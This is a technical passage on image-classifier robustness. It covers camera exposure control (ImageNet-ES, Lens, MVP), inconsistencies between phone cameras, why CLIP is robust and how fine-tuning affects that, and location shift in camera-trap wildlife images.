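Training on heavily edited images raised accuracy by more than 6 points on ImageNet-C but not at all on ImageNet-ES, much as Taori and colleagues had found for natural shifts. Training on real captures raised it by about 6 points on ImageNet-ES but less than 1 on ImageNet-C. Both halves of ImageNet-ES come from the same room, screen and camera, so part of the gain may be specific to that room.

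Edited pictures can still help a tester decide what to photograph. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, applied 18 software edits to the original pictures and recorded the average probability that each of 44 networks gave to the correct class. For each network, they used this average to rank the pictures it had classified correctly before editing. The lowest-ranked fifth contained 67% of the network's failures under the milder ImageNet-ES conditions, compared with 58% when pictures were ranked by confidence before editing and 20% expected for a random fifth.

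### Exposure can matter more than the network

The ImageNet-ES team compared auto exposure with the manual settings for 11 networks. These are four of the results:

| Network | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
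| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 with its best camera setting beat OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h, a large open version of CLIP, has about 120 times as many parameters.

ResNet-50 scored 18 points lower with auto exposure than with the average manual setting, even though some of the manual settings are far too dark or too bright. The camera may have overexposed the bright screen because its light meter averaged over the dark room around it. The team concludes more broadly that manufacturers design auto exposure for human eyes and that networks need something else. Some of the captures that networks classified best did look washed out to people.

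The best setting also depended on the light. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points at a single manual setting, compared with 2.4 to 4.4 points with auto exposure. Photographing pictures on a screen understates the effect of room light, because the screen produces its own light.

### Lens: choosing the exposure by confidence

If the best exposure varies, a camera could take several and let the network's output decide between them. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, which comes from the same research group, call their version of this Lens. It works in four steps:

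1. Software selects a set of candidate exposures, such as the 27 in the ImageNet-ES test half.
2. The camera photographs the scene with each of them.
3. The network classifies all the photographs and gives a confidence for each.
4. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence and uses its answer.

In symbols, if x(p) is the photograph taken with setting p, Lens chooses the p that maximises

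max over classes c of P(c | x(p))

Suppose a network classifies three exposures of a mug as "bucket" with a confidence of 0.4, "mug" with 0.8 and "mug" with 0.6. Lens keeps the second because its confidence is highest, so the final label is "mug". If the confidence for "bucket" had been 0.9, the final label would have been "bucket", even though the network classified two of the three exposures correctly. The method needs no labels or further training, but it works only if the network is usually less confident when it is wrong.

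For a second test, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, Baek and colleagues printed 1,000 of the pictures on banners, which reflect light like ordinary objects, and photographed them under six lighting conditions. They photographed each picture under each condition with 27 manual settings and five auto exposure shots, for a total of 192,000 captures. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 networks, which was 90.7% on the original pictures.

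| | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of the manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting for both datasets together | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and network | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both datasets. It also beat three methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust the network instead of the camera during use. When Baek and colleagues replaced confidence with scores designed to detect unfamiliar objects, accuracy fell by about 21 points on average.

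The comparison with a single setting overstates Lens's advantage, because the 73.4% on ImageNet-ES comes from a setting that had to suit both datasets. A setting chosen for ImageNet-ES alone, as in the "best manual setting" column of the earlier table, beats Lens by 1 to 4 points for all 11 networks that both studies tested. ResNet-50 scores 80.1% that way and 78.6% with Lens. The ImageNet-ES team chose that setting in hindsight, using the test labels, but an engineer with a fixed camera and fairly steady light might get most of the same gain by trying all 27 settings once on labelled pictures.

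The last row of the table is also a poor guide to how much further a method like Lens could improve, because it counts a picture as correct if any of the 27 exposures gives the right answer, even by chance. A program that was right one time in ten, independently at each exposure, would score 1 − 0.9²⁷, or 94%. The effect is smaller for real networks, which tend to repeat their mistakes at similar exposures, but some of the gap between Lens and the last row still comes from luck that no method could reproduce.

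### How long the captures take

Baek and colleagues report that 27 captures take 2.41 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 33 metres. Limiting Lens to the 18 settings with the fastest shutter speeds reduces the time to 0.16 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres.

Both times are sums of shutter times. They exclude the time the camera takes to change its aperture and read out the sensor, and the time the network takes to classify the pictures.

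On ImageNet-ES, EfficientNet-B0 scored 78.6% with the shorter list of 18 settings and 77.8% with all 27. On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, the shorter list lowered its accuracy from 39.6% to 31.4%, still above the 19.9% it got with auto exposure. The slow exposures probably matter more for a printed banner in weak light than for a bright screen.

### Voting over several exposures

In *Measurement Plasticity* (2026), Im, Lee and colleagues extended sensor control to vision-language models, using CLIP. They argue that confidence alone is a risky guide, because a model can be confident and wrong about a badly exposed picture.

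Their method, MVP, makes several altered copies of each exposure in the same set. It compares the mean and variance of CLIP's internal features with those for ordinary ImageNet pictures and keeps the exposures that match most closely. It then drops the copies for which CLIP's predictions are least confident and takes a majority vote among the rest. In the mug example, a vote would have given the right answer.

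| | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with auto exposure | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| CLIP with Lens | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| MVP | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Im and colleagues also tried to imitate other exposures by changing the hue, saturation and brightness of the auto-exposed pictures. On ImageNet-ES, these changes lowered the accuracy of all seven adaptation methods they tested them with. The result supports the argument that software can't restore what the camera didn't record.

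MVP favors exposures that make a scene resemble ImageNet, as measured by CLIP. The scenes in these tests are ImageNet pictures, which gives MVP an advantage it might lack elsewhere. Im and colleagues recommend MVP for static scenes, such as those in industrial inspection.

### Photographing twenty of the pictures again

All these gains come from two datasets made by one research group, which includes Im and colleagues. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains depend on how that group took its photographs, in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*.

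They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures in ImageNet-ES-Diverse. On the original group's captures of these 20, Lens beat auto exposure by 49.0% to 28.4%, so its advantage held in the sample. They then reprinted the pictures and photographed them with a different camera at five light levels, using the same 27 manual settings.

The team photographed printed pictures in four ways, using small and large prints and taking one set of photographs of each size with a wide view of the page and another zoomed in on the picture. A typical picture is 500 pixels wide, so its small print, at 600 dots per inch, is about 2 centimetres wide. The large prints are 13 centimetres wide. The team also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog. The table shows average accuracy over 12 network configurations.

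| | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting for each picture and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small prints, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large prints, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |
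| Real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 97.9% |

With the new prints, auto exposure matched Lens or beat it by 0.6 to 1.6 points. That difference is too small to mean much, since each network was tested on only 20 pictures under five lights, and a single picture accounts for 5 points. But Lens had led by more than 20 points on the same 20 pictures, and that lead disappeared in all four set-ups.

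The effect of Lens also varied between networks, which the averages don't show. On the large prints, Lens raised the accuracy of ResNet-152, EfficientNet-B0 and two versions of ResNet-50 by 2 to 9 points. Most of the other networks did better with auto exposure. An engineer would therefore have to test Lens with their own network and camera.

The evidence from real objects is weaker. Each network was tested on four objects under three lights, and of these 12 tests it got an average of 7.5 right with auto exposure and 6.2 with Lens. Auto exposure did better for eight network configurations and worse for two. The pilot also used 288 manual settings instead of 27, which may have given Lens more chances to choose a setting where the network was confident but wrong.

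The real-object results in the last column are very weak evidence that better camera control could still achieve a lot, though Yuan and colleagues take the column as a sign of this. Any of ImageNet's 118 dog classes counts as correct for the dog, any of 12 classes for the cars and any of 3 for the frog. With 288 tries per object and light, a program that picked among the 1,000 classes at random would be right at least once in about 88% of the tests. The printed pictures are better evidence, because the network had 27 tries and had to find the right one of 200 classes.

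### Why auto exposure did better the second time

Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible causes, none of which they could test separately:

- **Printing and focus.** The original captures look blurrier and show less detail than the new ones.
- **Light metering.** If the camera measured the whole frame, a white page around a small picture would have made it choose a darker exposure. The original auto exposure pictures do look dark.
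- **Lighting.** The original group placed two lamps near the banner, while Yuan and colleagues used one studio light in front of it.
- **The camera.** Different models measure light, set the ISO and process JPEGs in different ways.

In the table, the small prints with a wide view are the closest match to the original set-up, and the cropped pictures have a similar number of pixels. Lens scored only 3 points higher on them than on the original captures, and the best single setting scored 4 points higher, but auto exposure scored 25 points higher. Poor printing would probably have lowered all three scores, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. The problem seems to have been with the original auto exposure, caused by its metering, the lighting or the camera.

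Metering can't be the whole explanation either. The new small prints were also surrounded by white paper, and Yuan and colleagues' camera also metered several areas of the frame, yet its auto exposure worked well. The original uncropped photographs, with their camera settings, would show whether the first camera underexposed the pictures.

In the re-test, Lens scored about the same on the small prints as before, and it helped with many pictures when auto exposure was poor. But the claim that networks need a different exposure from people assumes that auto exposure is generally bad for networks, and in the new set-ups auto exposure did about as well as the best single setting. For a new camera, it makes sense to check first that the light meter is measuring the part of the frame that the network will be given.

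### When two phones disagree

Lens relies on the network's confidence to tell good photographs from bad ones. But when Cidon and colleagues got conflicting results from five phones, which happened on 14% to 17% of pictures, the network was usually about as confident in the wrong answer as in the right one. Phone photographs differ from one another much less than the exposures in ImageNet-ES do, so confidence may help to reject a nearly black picture but be of little use for choosing between two decent ones. That would also explain why Lens gained so little when auto exposure was already good.

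A network can give conflicting labels to photographs from the same phone. In one test, a Samsung Galaxy S10 on a fixed mount took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart. They looked the same to the eye, but the network labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

The phones' processors had almost no effect. Cidon and colleagues ran the network on five other phones, using identical picture files. With JPEGs, the results differed for 0.64% of the pictures, apparently because two phones decoded the files differently. With PNGs, all five gave the same results.

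To make the network more consistent, they fine-tuned it on Samsung photographs with an extra penalty. For each photograph x, training also used a second version x′, and the network minimised

total loss = classification loss on x + α × difference between its outputs for x and x′

where α sets how much consistency counts. They tried several kinds of second version and two ways of measuring the difference. The table shows the best result for each, as the share of pictures on which Samsung and iPhone photographs gave conflicting results.

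| Second version of each photograph | Conflicting results |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 6.6% |
| Random noise | 4.8% |
| Random changes in colour, brightness, contrast and compression | 4.5% |
| One of ten iPhone photographs of the same class | 4.2% |
| The matching iPhone photograph | 3.9% |

Ten iPhone photographs per class worked almost as well as a full matching set, so the method is practical for a developer who has to support a new phone. The random changes came close and need no new photographs. However, ordinary fine-tuning alone brought the conflicts down to 6.6%, which accounts for much of the reported 75% reduction.

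Bypassing each phone's own processing helped less. Only two of the five phones could save raw files, and when the same software converted those files, conflicts fell by about 11.5% relative to the phones' usual JPEGs. Tesla controls its own hardware and can use raw sensor readings in every car, but a developer whose app runs on other companies' phones has to use the images the phone provides.

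## CLIP: training on hundreds of millions of web pictures

A better exposure can make a camera's pictures more like those a network was trained on. The other option is to train the network on a wider range of pictures. In Taori and colleagues' tests, this helped only slightly on ImageNetV2. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a network that gained far more. It was trained on 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text, without ImageNet's labelled training pictures.

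*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, traces the idea back through several earlier attempts. In 2016, Joulin and colleagues trained AlexNet to predict words in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photographs from the YFCC dataset, which prepared it for other tasks about as well as training on ImageNet did. Another group used the text accompanying 30 million Flickr photographs to classify ImageNet's pictures, but reached only 11.5% accuracy, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's summary of its own work.

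### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of a picture and its caption closer in direction and pushes the vectors of mismatched pictures and captions apart. This is called a contrastive objective.

Take a batch of N pictures with their captions. Let uᵢ be the vector for picture i and vⱼ the vector for caption j, both scaled to length 1. Their product uᵢ · vⱼ is then 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The model's probability that caption j belongs to picture i is

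P(j | i) = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · vₖ / τ)

where the sum runs over all N captions, and τ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probability. The loss for picture i is −ln P(i | i), which is small when the right caption gets most of the probability. Training also does the reverse, choosing the right picture for each caption, and minimises the average of the two losses.

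Suppose a batch has three pairs, τ is 0.1, and a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to the other two captions. The right caption gets a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the similarity to its own caption to 0.5, the probability becomes 94% and the loss falls to 0.07.

OpenAI trained CLIP to pick each picture's caption out of 32,768. Many of those captions probably mention dogs, so a network that recognises only "dog" can't reliably match a photo of a dog to its caption. It also has to recognise other details the caption mentions, such as the breed, a beach or a frisbee.

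### Classifying with a list of names

To use CLIP for zero-shot classification, an engineer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's. ImageNet requires 1,000 captions. CLIP needs to compute the caption vectors only once, and they then work like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Averaging the vectors of several phrasings for each class can make the choice less sensitive to wording.

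An engineer can change CLIP's classes without any new pictures, but its predictions depend heavily on which class names are on the list. OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of faces with a list of race labels and a few offensive terms, including "criminal" and "animal". CLIP assigned an offensive term to about 32% of people aged 20 or under. Adding "child" to the list reduced this to about 9%. For a security camera, the list would also need a caption for empty frames.

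### The same score on ImageNet, a different score elsewhere

OpenAI compared its largest type of CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. The first two test sets in the table use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions, covers only 200 of them.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
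| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |

In OpenAI's results, accuracy was 11.9 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet for the ResNet and 6.1 points lower for CLIP, so CLIP closed about half of the gap. The difference between the models is much larger on ImageNet-R, but that result is less relevant to real-world cameras because ImageNet-R includes paintings and other artwork, which those cameras rarely record.

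The other sets in the comparison are usually ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A ResNet's score on ImageNet-A is therefore low by design, and the set probably exaggerates the advantage of any network that makes different mistakes.

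*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) averaged results over a group of natural shifts and calculated the share of its ImageNet accuracy that each network kept. The large CLIP model kept 94%, while ResNet-34, which scored only 2 points lower on ImageNet, kept 42%. The average includes datasets on which ResNets do especially badly, so the ImageNetV2 figures are a better guide to performance on ordinary photographs.

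### Was it the captions?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in many ways, so its scores alone can't show which differences helped. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) list five possible causes: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions used in training, the captions used to name the classes, and the contrastive objective. They took the first as settled by earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet, though these used far fewer pictures than CLIP's training.

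To test the training captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, and an old release of the database still listed each picture's web address. They used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training pictures. The text names the picture's class in 94% of cases, though often only in the tags. For example, one photographer titled a picture of a payphone "A Phone Call at Night".

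They then trained the same type of network on the same pictures, either with the captions and CLIP's objective or with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line, so for a given ImageNet accuracy they did about equally well on most of the shifted sets. Neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

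The captions even made training harder. The network trained on them reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the one trained on class labels. Replacing each caption with a standard phrase such as "a photo of a payphone" raised accuracy to 50.5%.

Next, Fang and colleagues trained on different pictures and used as little language as possible. They started with a network trained on 15 million YFCC pictures without captions, using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network with those classes as labels.

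| Training on YFCC | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both networks kept just under 53% of their ImageNet accuracy, and both had higher effective robustness than networks trained on ImageNet. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of pictures matters more than the captions. The captions still helped indirectly, by supplying rough labels for a collection that would have been very expensive to label by hand. Labeling ImageNet by hand took more than 25,000 workers.

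Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training pictures caused the gain. The comparison shows that training on YFCC makes networks more robust than training on ImageNet does, but the two datasets differ in other ways too, and nobody varied diversity alone. A developer collecting pictures for a new product can't yet tell from this work which kinds of variety to include.

### How guessing can look like robustness

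The wording of the class captions did not explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of class names and phrasings, some with random words around the class name. A few raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it much less accurate on ImageNet.

Suppose a program replaces ResNet-101's answer with a random guess on half of the pictures. Based on OpenAI's figures for the network, accuracy would fall from 76.2% to about 38.2% on ImageNet and from 64.3% to about 32.2% on ImageNetV2. On a logit line with a slope of 1 through the original scores, a network with 38.2% on ImageNet should get about 26% on ImageNetV2. The program therefore has 6 points of effective robustness, although it is worse than the original network on every test. It would fail Taori and colleagues' second check, relative robustness, because its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is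 32 points lower than the original network's.

Fang and colleagues also tested three methods that use contrastive or similar training on ImageNet's pictures without captions. These gave little or no effective robustness, so a contrastive objective alone doesn't explain CLIP's results either.

### The case for captions

Most of these experiments used networks with less than 50% accuracy on ImageNet, on the assumption that the same trends hold for more accurate ones. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) question this assumption in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*. They trained some networks with CLIP's objective and others with class labels that a program found by searching the captions. On two web collections, LAION and CC, the networks with class labels were sometimes more robust, but on YFCC they were always less robust.

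Feuer and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues less than the title of their paper suggests. Feuer and colleagues count class labels found in captions as a form of caption supervision, and Fang and colleagues also used such labels. Both groups found that a network can be robust without learning from whole sentences. They disagree about whether the training objective matters when the pictures are the same.

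The YFCC results may differ because Fang and colleagues' network had already learned from all 15 million pictures before it saw any labels. A network that sees only the labelled fraction gets far fewer pictures. Some of Feuer and colleagues' YFCC experiments used about the same number of pictures each time:

| YFCC pictures | Training method | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
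| 2 million at random | CLIP's objective | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| 2.2 million whose captions name a class | CLIP's objective | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| 2.2 million whose captions name a class | Class labels | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Choosing pictures by their captions doubled the average accuracy on the shifted sets, while changing the training objective made a difference of 2.4 points. All three networks are very inaccurate, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to networks accurate enough to be useful. But the comparison shows that captions also matter as a way to filter the training pictures.

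Feuer and colleagues also cite Santurkar and colleagues, who compared networks trained with captions to networks trained with SimCLR by fitting a new classifier to each network's features. Captions helped when the dataset was large enough and the captions described the pictures clearly and consistently. Fang and colleagues' results don't rule out this benefit, because Flickr titles such as "A Phone Call at Night" are a poor test of it.

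Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) later addressed the low accuracy of these experiments by making the task smaller. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, they limited it to 100 ImageNet classes and labelled more than 50,000 extra pictures. They combined these with pictures from existing collections and trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 2.4 million in total. Its accuracy and robustness were comparable to those of a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million pictures.

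This is strong evidence that a network can be robust without CLIP's objective or hundreds of millions of pictures. The comparison favours the smaller network, because all its training pictures came from searches for the 100 classes in the test, while CLIP had to learn from pictures of all kinds. An engineer who knows exactly which classes a camera must recognise has the same advantage, if varied pictures of those classes exist.

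The same group had reached a different conclusion in a meta-analysis the year before. Among more than 200 networks, only three kept at least 90% of their ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts. All three were large and had been trained with captions and a contrastive objective on at least 400 million pictures. Because they shared all four properties, we can't tell from them which ones matter, and the later experiment did without at least two.

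### Had CLIP already seen the test?

CLIP's 400 million training pictures may include copies of the test pictures, or pictures so similar that CLIP hardly has to generalise. ImageNetV2's photographs were on Flickr for years before anyone trained CLIP. Copies of ObjectNet's pictures are less likely, because workers took them for the test, but the training set may still include many similar household scenes. OpenAI has kept the training set private, so outsiders can't check.

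Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed every web picture that was more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training pictures are, then trained CLIP on the rest. The models did not lose significant accuracy on the shifted sets, and they remained far more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet that had the same ImageNet accuracy.

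A filter that removes similar pictures should also remove exact copies. The result makes it unlikely that copies or close matches explain most of CLIP's advantage, and it fits Fang and colleagues' view that a network learns more useful features from a broad collection of pictures.

A filter that removes the training pictures most similar to the test pictures may take out some sketches of violins but leave thousands of other drawings, from which a network can still learn what a drawn violin looks like. A ResNet trained on ImageNet has far fewer drawings to learn from. CLIP's lead after such filtering therefore doesn't show that it can handle kinds of pictures it has never seen. To find out how much the drawings matter, researchers have to sort the training pictures into photographs and drawings, train on the photographs alone, and test on drawings. A large drop in accuracy would mean that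 much of CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch comes from having seen drawings in training. Its lead on ImageNetV2, which consists of photographs, would be harder to explain that way.

### What fine-tuning takes away

Developers who want higher accuracy usually fine-tune CLIP on labelled pictures from their task. OpenAI tried a mild version of this by keeping CLIP's picture network fixed and fitting a new last layer to ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy across seven shifted test sets did not improve. By contrast, ordinary networks that do better on ImageNet usually improve about as much on ImageNetV2.

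OpenAI compares a network trained on a benchmark to a student who revises only from past exam papers. This comparison needs care, because Recht and colleagues found little sign that networks had adapted to the particular pictures in ImageNet's test. The new last layer more likely learned patterns found across ImageNet, such as its typical backgrounds and its tendency to use the label "pickelhaube" rather than "military uniform". Learning these patterns raises the score only on tests that share them.

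Fine-tuning the whole network can do more damage because it also changes the features. Suppose CLIP has learned from web pictures to recognise a chair lying on its side. If the fine-tuning set has only upright chairs, changes that improve recognition of those chairs may weaken this ability without raising the training loss. Fang and colleagues cite a finding by Andreassen and colleagues that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. This is less of a concern when the fine-tuning pictures come from the deployed camera, because the network is then trained on the kind of pictures it will be used on.

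### Averaging the two networks

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning. Weights here are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ = (1 − a) × θ₀ + a × θ₁

Setting a = 0 gives the original CLIP, and a = 1 gives the fine-tuned network. The engineer picks a value in between. The result is a single network of the same size, so it takes no longer to run.

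If only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' scores for each class. Suppose a camera records a chair on its side:

| | Score for "chair" | Score for "table" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | Chair |
| Fine-tuned | 2.0 | 2.4 | Table |
| Average (a = 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.2 | Chair |

On a typical ImageNet picture, the fine-tuned network may be the one that is clearly right, so its score can decide the answer. The average can therefore be more accurate than either network if each tends to be confident where the other is wrong, but it won't help with pictures that both get wrong.

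When fine-tuning changes every layer of a deep network, averaging the weights no longer gives the average of the scores. Averaging the weights can still work because both versions started from the same weights and fine-tuning usually doesn't change them much. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch would normally give useless predictions.

Feuer and colleagues say that Wortsman and colleagues' method narrowed the gap but did not fully restore the original CLIP's robustness. The best value of a also depends on the target. A tester who looks only at ImageNet accuracy may choose a value too close to 1, so it is safer to compare a few values on several hundred labelled frames from the camera.

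### How much of the gap remains

CLIP's successors used the same approach with more data. ALIGN trained on 1.8 billion pictures paired with text, and BASIC on 6.6 billion. The table's figures come from a 2022 meta-analysis by Feuer and colleagues. A network's average accuracy on the natural shifts is its ImageNet accuracy multiplied by the share of that accuracy it kept.

| Network | ImageNet | Share kept | Average on natural shifts |
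|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 42% | 31% |
| CLIP | 75.5% | 94% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained without captions | 88.3% | 81% | 71% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% | 98% | 75% |
| BASIC | 85.7% | 97% | 83% |

EfficientNet-L2 lost much more accuracy than CLIP but still did as well on the shifted sets, because its ImageNet accuracy was 13 points higher. A developer choosing between them for a camera would have no reason to prefer CLIP, despite its higher effective robustness. BASIC had high accuracy and lost little of it on the shifted sets, which brought the average gap down to about 2 points.

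That average makes the gap look smaller than it is, and the gap on each test set is more informative than any average. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, 70.1% on ImageNetV2 and 88.9% on ImageNet-R. The last two scores average 79.5%, so by this method CLIP would have kept 104% of its ImageNet accuracy. Yet it lost 6 points on ImageNetV2, which has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. ImageNet-R is easier in one respect, because it has only 200 classes to tell apart.

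The meta-analysis also covered artificial shifts, such as blur, noise and JPEG compression, where CLIP lost its advantage. It kept 68% of its accuracy, compared with 82% for EfficientNet-L2, and none of the networks reached 90%. Deployed cameras often produce blurred, noisy and heavily compressed frames. In the ImageNet-ES tests, even the large OpenCLIP model lost nearly 16 points with auto exposure. Larger CLIP models also did not narrow the gap between regions on Dollar Street.

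### The web is a selection too

Much of the filtering of CLIP's training data happened when people chose what to put online, as it did for ImageNet, although OpenAI describes the data as unfiltered. CLIP's web collection is broader than ImageNet, but it probably also contains few frames of empty corridors.

The subjects are also very unevenly distributed. When Fang and colleagues searched YFCC's captions for the names of ImageNet classes, nearly nine in ten pictures matched no class or more than one. Of the pictures they kept, one class had 280,351, about a sixth of the total, while another had just one. Captions are selective too, because people mention what they find interesting. A lamp post may stand behind the bride in a thousand wedding pictures without a caption ever mentioning it, and CLIP's training objective does little to make it learn details that captions leave out.

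OpenAI's own tests show that CLIP can perform poorly outside the range of its training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most beginners' programs can classify, zero-shot CLIP was right 88% of the time, compared with 99.75% for people. It could read printed text in photographs fairly well, but it had probably seen few images like those in MNIST. CLIP also did only slightly better than guessing when judging how close the nearest car was in a photograph. People seldom write that distance in a caption, but a car's vision system may have to estimate it in every frame.

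## Camera traps: animals at places the network has not seen

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place and that a sensor triggers when something warm or moving passes. Many of its pictures show an empty clearing or only part of an animal, such as the back half of a deer, and pictures like these rarely appear on the web. Ecologists use camera traps to monitor animal populations, often with hundreds of cameras in one study, and experts spend a great deal of time sorting the pictures by hand.

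*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) describes one deployment, in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. A researcher mounted 60 cameras on trees across 300 square kilometres, each facing an animal trail or an open area with signs of animals. The researcher avoided sites with tall grass, which can cause false triggers. The cameras took 630,544 pictures from 2016 to 2019. A person still chooses the viewpoint of a camera trap, but nobody chooses when it takes each picture or discards the failed ones.

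*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) lists six things that make animals hard to recognize in camera-trap pictures: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, bushes and rocks in the way, camouflage, and animals too close to fit in the frame. *WildIng* (2026) attributes the blur to slow shutter speeds. At night, some cameras use a white flash and others use infrared light, which gives a grey picture.

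Wind and heat rising from the ground also trigger the sensor, which produces empty frames. Some frames are also empty because an animal walks out of view before the camera finishes its sequence, which in Beery and colleagues' data is one to five frames at about one per second. Biologists identify an unclear animal by flipping between the frames of a sequence. The right label for a frame may therefore depend on details visible only in the next frame, and a network that gets one frame at a time doesn't have those details.

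### The same species against a new background

Beery and colleagues wanted to vary the location while keeping the kinds of animal the same. They randomly chose 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 pictures that each showed one of 15 kinds of animal or no animal. They trained the network on pictures taken at ten of the locations on even days, then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten locations on odd days and on pictures from nine other locations. They used the remaining location to decide when to stop training.

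They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained Inception-v3 network on whole images and then on images cropped to hand-drawn boxes around the animals. The table's error rates exclude empty frames. In the sequence rows, the network's most confident prediction is used for the whole sequence.

| What the network classified | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.1% | 41.0% |
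| Whole pictures, by sequence | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Cropped pictures | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped pictures, by sequence | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The error rate roughly doubled at new locations in every row. Cropping reduced the accuracy gap from 22 points to 11, but mostly because it made the task easier everywhere. On the logit scale, moving to a new location lowered accuracy by 1.08 with whole pictures and 1.01 with crops, so cropping hardly reduced the shift itself. Crops still show the local light, the camera's angle and colours, and some of the ground around the animal. The same individual animals may also pass a known camera on both odd and even days.

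An unchanging background can mislead a network because each location has its own mix of species. If nine in ten animals at a rocky site are coyotes, a network that recognises the rocks can label any blurred shape "coyote" and usually be right. At another rocky site, where most animals are bobcats, this produces errors. Beery and colleagues think class frequencies probably don't explain the drop, since the known and new locations have similar totals for each species. But this kind of error depends on the mix at each site, so similar totals don't rule it out.

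More pictures from the same ten locations would not have solved the problem. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training crops, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Varying the number of training locations between two and ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten. They estimated, from lines fitted to the results for each species, that a network needs 10,000 examples to do as well at a new location as it does with 500 at a known one. This factor of 20 is rough, because the lines fit loosely, with an average r² of 0.26.

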